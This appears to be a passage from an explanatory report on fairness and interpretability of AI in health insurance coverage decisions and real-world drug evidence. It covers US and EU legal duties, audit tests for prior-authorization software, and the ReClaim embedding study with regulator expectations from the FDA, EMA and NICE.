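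These laws leave out many people. Most workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance laws. This form of preemption is old and unrelated to AI policy.

The newer dispute is over whether the federal government should override state AI laws generally. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order alone cannot preempt state law, though the threat of lawsuits may lead states to weaken their rules. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection laws in place. A law aimed at AI in prior authorization is both an AI law and a consumer protection, so it could be preempted or left in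 place. KFF calls the fate of state rules on coverage decisions an open question.

### Pricing, public benefits and explanations in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. One is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in health and life insurance. Another is deciding, on behalf of a public authority, whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. A spending model that sets a person's health insurance premium would therefore be high-risk, and a prior authorization tool at a public health insurer most likely would be too. A private insurer's review of a single treatment request is harder to classify because it involves neither pricing nor a public benefit.

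The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it for human oversight, but it sets no numerical fairness standard. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as race to detect bias, which could help avoid the missing-data problem that hampers American audits. Public bodies, and insurers that use AI to price health or life insurance, must assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

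These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The current consolidated text gives the date that now applies.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a listed high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The organization using the system must explain the AI's role and the decision's main elements. American denial notices generally have to give the reason for the decision but not the AI's role in it.

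EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that supplying a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that an organization could explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

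### A test for each rule

Few of these rules specify a measure, so an insurer or regulator has to choose one. The table matches each legal duty to the closest fairness criteria and explanation methods that researchers use.

| Rule | Fairness measure it implies | Explanation that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage: individual circumstances | None for groups | The facts in this patient's record that decided the case, and the criterion they failed to meet |
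| Medicare Advantage and state laws: professional review | None | The reviewer's own clinical reason |
| Employer plans: "full and fair" review | Similar treatment of similar cases | Specific reasons, the plan terms and the clinical judgment |
| Section 1557 | None named; equal rates of wrongly denied care across protected groups would fit | None owed to the patient, but the insurer needs to know which inputs measure protected traits |
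| State bans on discrimination | None named in most summaries; the same error rates would fit | Evidence for the regulator, by group |
| State disclosure and reporting | None, unless the state breaks the counts down by group | A statement that the insurer used AI |
| State inspection powers | Whatever the regulator chooses to test | Enough access to rerun the model on edited records |
| EU AI Act: insurance pricing | None named; calibration within groups and predictive ratios would fit | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, based on tests of the model |
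| EU AI Act: public benefits | None named; equal rates of wrongly refused benefits would fit | The same, with a counterfactual where possible |

An insurer can edit old requests to test whether its software meets the duty to consider individual circumstances. Suppose a procedure requires six weeks of failed physical therapy. The insurer takes 200 requests that document the therapy, removes every mention of it and runs the software again. If most recommendations to approve don't change, the software isn't accounting for a coverage requirement. The insurer can also change only the clinic's name or the patient's address. If the recommendation changes, the software is using information that the criteria don't mention.

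This test measures whether the software responds to the right facts, not whether the therapy requirement is fair to patients who live three hours from a physical therapist. CMS would have to answer that question, because WISeR's companies apply Medicare's existing criteria.

### What human review leaves unmeasured

CMS and most state laws rely on a clinician to review denials. This can catch mistakes in individual cases, but it doesn't measure fairness across groups. Suppose two groups of patients each submit 1,000 requests, of which 800 meet the coverage criteria. The software automatically approves 700 of the valid requests from the first group, whose clinics write detailed notes, and 500 from the second, whose clinics write shorter ones. Clinicians review the rest. They refuse all the requests that don't qualify and, by mistake, 20% of the valid requests they review from each group, which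 is 20 from the first group and 60 from the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests | 800 | 800 |
| Approved by software | 700 | 500 |
| Valid requests sent to clinicians | 100 | 300 |
| Valid requests wrongly refused | 20 | 60 |
| Share of valid requests wrongly refused | 2.5% | 7.5% |

A clinician reviewed every refusal and was equally accurate for both groups. Patients in the second group were still three times as likely to be denied care they qualified for, because the software sent more of them to an imperfect reviewer. The insurers' survey is therefore less reassuring, since software that only issues approvals can still cause unequal denials.

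CMS could look for such a gap by having independent clinicians check random samples of refusals and approvals from each group without seeing the original decisions. If one refusal in five were wrong, checking about 250 refusals per group would be enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. WISeR has more than enough refusals overall, but perhaps too few in the smallest groups. CMS's published payment method scores accuracy and timeliness and doesn't mention results by patient group.

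Human review doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful either. Suppose the software gives extra scrutiny to requests from clinics that have had many refusals. A reviewer finds that one of these requests lacks a scan and refuses it. The letter correctly cites the missing scan but omits the clinic's history of refusals, which led to the review. Meanwhile, the software may have approved ten requests from other clinics that also lacked a scan. An auditor could discover this by sending some automatically approved requests to the same reviewers and counting how many they would have refused.

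EFF also questions whether reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). CMS answers that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, using standardized and evidence-based procedures. CMS could test this by hiding the software's recommendation from reviewers in a random sample of cases. If reviewers refused noticeably fewer requests in that sample, the software would be influencing decisions that CMS attributes to clinicians.

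## Fairness and interpretability when models help produce treatment evidence

Coverage criteria depend on evidence about which treatments work and how safe they are. Randomized trials provide the strongest evidence, but they take years and often leave out older people and people with several illnesses. Insurers and regulators therefore also use real-world evidence, which researchers draw from routine care data such as insurance claims. If a foundation model helps choose which patients to compare and chooses poorly for one group, a study can reach the wrong conclusion about a drug for that group.

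### Comparing treatments without a randomized trial

Confounding occurs when something that affects which treatment people get also affects their outcome. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes start drug A or drug B, and half of them have obesity. Doctors give drug A to 80% of the people with obesity and 20% of the others. Neither drug affects depression, but 20% of the people with obesity develop it, compared with 10% of the others. Depression then develops in 90 of the 500 people on drug A and 60 of the 500 on drug B. Drug A seems to raise the risk by half compared with drug B, but only because more of the people taking it have obesity.

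Researchers often deal with this by estimating a propensity score, the probability that a person would get drug A given the facts x in their earlier record:

e(x) = P(drug A | x)

Here the score is 0.8 for people with obesity and 0.2 for the others. If the researchers pair each person on drug A with someone on drug B who has the same score, they get 200 pairs, with 30 cases of depression on each side. This removes the false effect, but 600 of the 1,000 people have no match and are left out. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (2025) describes alternatives to matching, such as weighting each person by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they got. None of these methods can adjust for a factor that can't be inferred from the data. If nothing in the claims indicated who had obesity, everyone's score would be 0.5 and the false effect would remain.

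Target trial emulation helps researchers avoid mistakes in study design. They write down the randomized trial they would like to run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcomes would count. Then they copy each part as closely as the records allow. They can't copy the random assignment, so they use a method such as propensity scores instead.

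Researchers can estimate the remaining bias using negative control outcomes, which the treatments can't plausibly affect, such as impacted earwax. If doctors diagnose earwax 17% more often in people on drug A, even after matching, the difference must come from chance or bias. Perhaps people on drug A see doctors more often, which would also make them more likely to be diagnosed with depression. The earwax result therefore gives a rough idea of the error in the depression result.

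### ReClaim's study of three classes of diabetes drug

Ma and colleagues used ReClaim's embeddings in a target trial emulation adapted from earlier research on diabetes drugs and psychiatric illness. From a million people held out of training, they identified 7,246 adults with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug (such as semaglutide), an SGLT-2 inhibitor or a DPP-4 inhibitor between 2019 and 2024. They excluded people with type 1 diabetes or kidney failure in the year before the first prescription.

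The team estimated propensity scores with LASSO logistic regression, which sets the weights of less useful variables to zero. One version used age, sex, medical conditions and classes of medication from the year before the first prescription. A second added embeddings from Delphi, an earlier Transformer that predicts diseases, which the team retrained on MarketScan. A third added ReClaim's embeddings instead. In each version, the team matched people one to one and compared the rates of six psychiatric outcomes and a set of negative controls.

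They summarized the remaining bias as expected absolute systematic error, or EASE. The method separates chance from bias in the negative control results and treats the bias as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

EASE = E|b|, where b ~ N(μ, σ²)

By convention, b is an error in the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, so an EASE of 0.16 means that results are typically off by a factor of about 1.17. EASE is 0.16 if every result is off by 0.16 in the same direction, but also if the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.20.

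| Comparison | EASE, ordinary variables | EASE with Delphi | EASE with ReClaim | Pairs, ordinary variables | Pairs with ReClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs and DPP-4 inhibitors | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 1,115 | 927 |
| GLP-1 drugs and SGLT-2 inhibitors | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2,052 | 1,839 |
| SGLT-2 and DPP-4 inhibitors | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1,164 | 1,033 |

ReClaim's embeddings reduced EASE in all three comparisons, by an average of 72% compared with the ordinary variables. Delphi's embeddings barely helped in two comparisons and made the third worse. Delphi uses only demographics and diagnoses, while ReClaim also uses drugs, procedures, payments and plan details. That may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and design. A more complex model doesn't always help with this task. In an assessment cited by the survey, propensity scores from deep learning did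 not consistently balance patients' characteristics better than scores from logistic regression.

The benefit is mainly greater precision. With ordinary variables, the rate ratio for depression on GLP-1 drugs compared with DPP-4 inhibitors was 0.88 before correction with the negative controls and 1.00 after it (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.45). With ReClaim's embeddings, the corrected ratio was 0.98 (0.80 to 1.19). Both corrected ratios point to little or no average difference, but the second interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale because the correction adds less uncertainty when there is less bias to correct.

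### Reasons for caution about the result

The embeddings also made people harder to match, reducing the number of matched pairs by 10% to 17%. The published results don't describe the people who were lost. Some of the improvement may come from excluding people who were hard to compare rather than from adjusting better for the rest. Ma and colleagues could test this by rerunning the ordinary version on only the people matched in the ReClaim version.

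The paper gives no confidence intervals for EASE, so it is hard to tell how much of each improvement is due to chance. Some of the roughly 90 negative controls are also doubtful. They include flatulence and abnormal stools, although GLP-1 drugs often cause digestive side effects, and nicotine dependence and opioid abuse, which researchers are studying as possible targets for these drugs. If a drug does change one of these outcomes, the method counts the effect as bias. The team dropped any outcome found in fewer than 0.5% of the cohort, or about 36 people, which probably removed rare entries such as jellyfish poisoning.

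The schizophrenia results suggest that negative controls can miss a bias specific to one outcome. In the ReClaim version, 5 of 927 people on GLP-1 drugs had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder during follow-up, compared with 19 of 927 on DPP-4 inhibitors. The corrected rate ratio was 0.25, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.67. The difference is more likely to reflect prescribing than a drug effect, since it would be remarkable for a drug to prevent three-quarters of such diagnoses. People who already had schizophrenia may have been less likely to get a GLP-1 drug, and earlier psychiatric illness is not among the published exclusions. Negative controls such as earwax and ankle sprains would reveal little about that kind of bias.

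The study also lacks a comparison between ReClaim and a propensity score built from thousands of individual named claims codes, which would help a buyer or regulator. Ma and colleagues compared ReClaim with a shorter list of conditions and drug classes. The larger score might have removed as much bias as the embeddings did. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) cites several studies of such large-scale scores, including one on adjusting for confounders that the data measure only indirectly.

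### Bias that remains in one group

EASE describes a whole matched population, and Ma and colleagues do not break it down by group. Suppose 80% of the people in a comparison have commercial insurance and 20% have Medicaid, and the error is 0.16 in both groups. Adding an embedding cuts it to 0.01 for people with commercial insurance and changes nothing for people with Medicaid. The overall error is then roughly

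0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04

This is the same improvement, from 0.16 to 0.04, that the team reported for GLP-1 drugs and DPP-4 inhibitors. Averaging can hide even more when errors run in opposite directions. An error of +0.16 for people with Medicaid and −0.04 for the others would average out to zero.

Such a gap is plausible because an embedding summarizes only recorded care. If Beth has depression that no doctor has diagnosed, her claims give the model little to adjust for. Adjustment may therefore work best for people who already get good care.

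A drug can also affect groups differently. If a study finds that GLP-1 drugs raise the rate of depression only among people with Medicaid, an insurer needs to know whether the drug's effect or the study's bias differs between groups. An insurer that mistakes the bias for a drug effect might restrict the drug for people whose risk of depression it doesn't raise.

### Testing overlap, balance and negative controls by group

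Researchers can look for this problem by repeating three standard checks within each group.

**Overlap** means that people with similar histories sometimes get one drug and sometimes the other. Ma and colleagues report adequate overlap, but their plots leave out everyone who couldn't be matched. To check overlap by group, a study should start with everyone eligible and report the share of each group that was matched. If 90% of commercial members but only 50% of Medicaid members were matched, the result describes an unusual half of the Medicaid group.

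**Balance** means that the matched people on each drug have similar characteristics. Researchers usually measure it with the standardized difference:

d = (mean on drug A − mean on drug B) / √[(s²_A + s²_B) / 2]

Here s² is the variance among people on each drug, and a d between −0.1 and 0.1 usually counts as good balance. Suppose 40% of women on drug A and 30% on drug B have had depression, compared with 10% and 20% of men. If half the people on each drug are women, the overall share is 25% on both drugs, so d is zero overall, but it is 0.21 for women and −0.28 for men. Ma and colleagues publish no balance figures, overall or by group.

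Negative controls within a group measure its remaining bias directly, but doing so takes many people. With 40 independent negative controls, each affecting 5% of people, a study could use 927 pairs to estimate the average bias to within about 0.06. In a group with a tenth of those pairs, the margin would be about 0.20, too wide to distinguish an error of 0.16 from no error. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take nearly 1,500 pairs in the group, more than the whole study had for two of its three comparisons. Real negative controls tend to occur in the same people, so the number of pairs needed is probably higher.

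More data could solve much of this problem. The 7,246 people came from a sample of one million, and at the same rate the full set of 120 million would contain about 870,000. However, ReClaim has already trained on claims from most of those people, including many from after they started a drug. Future developers who want to run group checks should hold out a larger sample before pretraining.

Researchers can also use outcomes from before the treatment began. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out that a treatment can't change an outcome that has already happened:

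Y_pre(with treatment) = Y_pre(without treatment)

A drug cannot affect emergency visits that happen before it is first prescribed, so its estimated effect on those visits should be zero in every subgroup. To test ReClaim, a researcher could end each history six months before the first prescription, match people across treatment groups on the resulting embeddings, and compare their emergency visits in those six months. A difference among Medicaid members would reveal a bias in that group. The test is imperfect because the reasons for choosing a drug often appear only in the final weeks before the prescription.

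### People missing from the data

Group checks can't help people who aren't in the data, such as the uninsured. ReClaim's study also misses drugs that people bought without using their insurance. Someone who pays cash for semaglutide leaves no claim, so the study might count them as a new user of another drug.

The average effect of a drug in the whole population depends on every group:

average effect = Σ (group's share of the population × effect in that group)

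If a group is missing, its effect in this sum has to be assumed. Matching adds to the problem by removing people for whom doctors nearly always choose the same drug. The ReClaim result applies to insured people who could plausibly have received either drug, and an insurer needs another reason to apply it to anyone else.

Researchers can run the group checks by age, sex, state and type of insurance, but not by race, which MarketScan doesn't record. To check by race, they would have to repeat the study with other data, such as the Medicaid files with self-reported race.

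### What a reviewer can't see in an embedding

A reviewer can read the list of variables in an ordinary propensity model and notice if something important is missing. For example, a psychiatrist might ask why a study of depression didn't adjust for past suicide attempts. The largest ReClaim model supplies 2,048 unnamed numbers instead of a list of named variables, so the psychiatrist can't tell whether the study adjusted for past suicide attempts.

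Explanation methods can suggest which codes affect a model's output, but researchers must also argue that they adjusted for everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Other experts can challenge this medical claim only if they know what the adjustment included. ReClaim's accuracy at predicting disease can't show that the adjustment was sufficient, because, as *Medical world models in healthcare* argues, comparing treatments also requires sound causal assumptions.

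An embedding can also contain too much. Suppose an insurer's drug list covers GLP-1 drugs generously, and this has no effect on depression except through the drugs people take. The drug list predicts treatment but isn't a confounder. Adjusting for it can make the remaining bias worse. In a simple linear model, if the bias is b before the adjustment and the drug list explains a share R² of the variation in treatment, the bias becomes

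b / (1 − R²)

If the drug list explains half of the variation in which drug people get, the bias doubles, for example from 0.05 to 0.10. This happens because comparing people with the same drug list removes variation caused by harmless reasons for getting one drug instead of the other. Unrecorded differences, such as the severity of someone's illness, then account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

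ReClaim's histories contain several clues to a plan's drug list, including the type of plan, the state and past payments. The loss of matched pairs would be consistent with this problem, since people are harder to match when their treatment is easier to predict, but a real confounder would have the same effect. Because EASE fell in every comparison, any amplification was probably smaller than the benefit, at least for biases that affect the negative controls. That evidence is less useful for schizophrenia, where the most important bias may not affect the controls.

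### Checks that use named variables

Without explaining the embedding, researchers can check whether it produced comparable groups of patients. After matching, they can calculate the standardized difference between the groups for every named variable in the claims, including ones they left out of the propensity model, such as past suicide attempts or visits to a psychiatrist. Good balance on variables the model never received directly is reassuring. But this check covers only what claims record, and claims don't contain blood sugar results or reliable body weights, both of which influence the choice of diabetes drug.

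Linking some patients to their health records would let researchers check whether the matched groups also had similar weight and blood sugar. If they did, a reviewer would have better reason to trust the match. The linked patients might differ from the rest, so the researchers should report how many people in each group they could link.

To look for amplification, a researcher can delete the plan, state and payment tokens from each history, compute new embeddings and repeat the study. If EASE stays the same and more people can be matched, the deleted tokens probably helped little. If EASE rises, the tokens may have been proxies for an important factor, such as income. A developer might need to retrain the model for a fair test, since ReClaim was not trained on histories without those tokens. The researcher should also check that the month of the first prescription doesn't reveal which drug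 the person started, because ReClaim groups claims by month.

Another option is to compare sites. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026) tests a learned stand-in for unrecorded confounders by comparing five-year survival at different treatment centers. After matching on recorded variables, the survival gap grew in 19 of 30 pairs of centers, and adding the learned factor narrowed it in 16 of those 19. This is encouraging but easy to overrate, because a gap that has just grown may shrink again by chance, and centers can differ in quality as well as in their patients. The test also doesn't identify what the learned factor represents.

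None of these checks can prove that a study has adjusted for everything important, and ordinary studies cannot prove it either. But outside experts can look for omissions in an ordinary study's list of variables, whereas with an embedding they depend on whichever checks the researchers ran.

### The US drug regulator's seven steps

A company might submit such a study to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to support a claim about a drug's safety. The most relevant document is the FDA's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which describes seven steps for establishing that a model is credible for a specific purpose. The table applies these steps to the diabetes study, which Ma and colleagues presented as a demonstration and not as a submission.

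| Step | Applied to the diabetes study |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | For example, do people who start a GLP-1 drug develop depression more often than similar people who start a DPP-4 inhibitor? |
| 2. Define the model's role | ReClaim supplies extra variables for the propensity score. The company must also list any other evidence, such as trials. |
| 3. Assess the risk | This depends on how much the answer relies on the model and how much harm a wrong answer could do. |
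| 4. Plan the tests | Describe the model and its data, then choose tests, including overlap, balance and negative controls. |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the tests on people the model has not seen. The million held-out people meet this condition. |
| 6. Document the results | Report every result and any change to the plan. Ma and colleagues mention no plan registered in advance. |
| 7. Decide if the model is adequate | It may be adequate for a supporting analysis but not for the main evidence. |

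The third step has the most influence on the rest. In FDA's example, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone. For the diabetes study, the risk would be high if a company relied mainly on the matched comparison to justify removing a warning about suicidal thoughts. It would be lower if researchers had already answered the question in randomized trials and used the study only to check whether the answer held in routine care.

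For a high-risk use, the study would not fully meet the fourth step. Under the draft, developers should give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and EASE has none. They should also identify the data behind any pretrained model, which Ma and colleagues do in detail. Finally, they should say whether the data include enough people who represent the population in question. Ma and colleagues could do this for age, sex and type of insurance, but not for race.

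The draft addresses fairness mostly through the quality of the data. A footnote warns that a model can perform worse for populations with too few people in the data, and companies should describe potential biases. But the draft doesn't name a fairness measure, so a company could follow it and still report bias only for the whole population. Companies should also explain how they built a model, but they don't have to explain what each number in an embedding means. The group checks and the tests on named variables would fit well in the fourth step, but the company or FDA's reviewers would have to propose them.

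If a model isn't credible enough, under the seventh step the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, add data, introduce controls to limit the risk, or change the method. For this study, it would be sensible to use a propensity score with named variables as the main analysis and report the ReClaim version beside it. If the two disagreed, reviewers would know to look further.

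The steps are draft recommendations. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described them that way in mid-2026, and the agency does not appear to have finalized them since. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh had raised doubts about the agency's plans. The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority.

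To recompute the propensity scores, a reviewer would need the patients' histories as well as the model. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE* reports that the agency is looking for ways to help companies submit such data. Commercial licenses for databases like MarketScan could make submission harder.

### European and British expectations

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, adopted a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what treatments to pay for, published a position statement on AI in evidence generation in August 2024. NICE's 2022 framework for real-world evidence recommends target trial emulation.

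| | FDA draft, 2025 | EMA reflection paper, 2024 | NICE position statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Representative data and a description of potential biases | Efforts to obtain balanced training data, with attention to the grounds of discrimination in EU law | Attention to the risk of algorithmic bias |
| Transparency | A description of the model, its data and its training | A preference for interpretable models, and a justification for using a black box | A clear declaration and justification of any use of AI, with human oversight |
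| Validation | Independent test data, with stricter tests for riskier uses | Models fixed before final testing, with more scrutiny when the effect on patients or regulators is large | Technical and external validation, in proportion to the risk |

The EMA's position on transparency would be the hardest for ReClaim to satisfy. A company can use a black-box model if it shows that interpretable models perform poorly or unreliably. Ma and colleagues have shown that adjusting for a short list of ordinary variables left more bias than adjusting for their embeddings, but a company would probably also need to try a large propensity score built from named codes. The EMA also encourages companies to use explanation methods with black-box models, but a list of influential codes wouldn't show that the study had adjusted for every important confounder.

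NICE asks whether AI adds enough value to justify its use, and a company could cite the narrower confidence intervals as evidence that it does. NICE would also need to know whether the result applies to patients in England, who have different access to drugs and no American insurance plans. The team's tests on hospital records covered disease prediction, so they don't externally validate the drug comparison. A company could repeat the study with British health records, but those records lack the payment and plan details that ReClaim partly relies on.

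In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. The principles are general and set no limit on bias within a group. NICE's statement sets no such limit either, although equality law requires NICE to consider how its recommendations affect people with protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability. A company submitting the same study to all three bodies would have to set its own limit in advance, as in an audit of a spending model, and report negative-control results for each group with confidence intervals.
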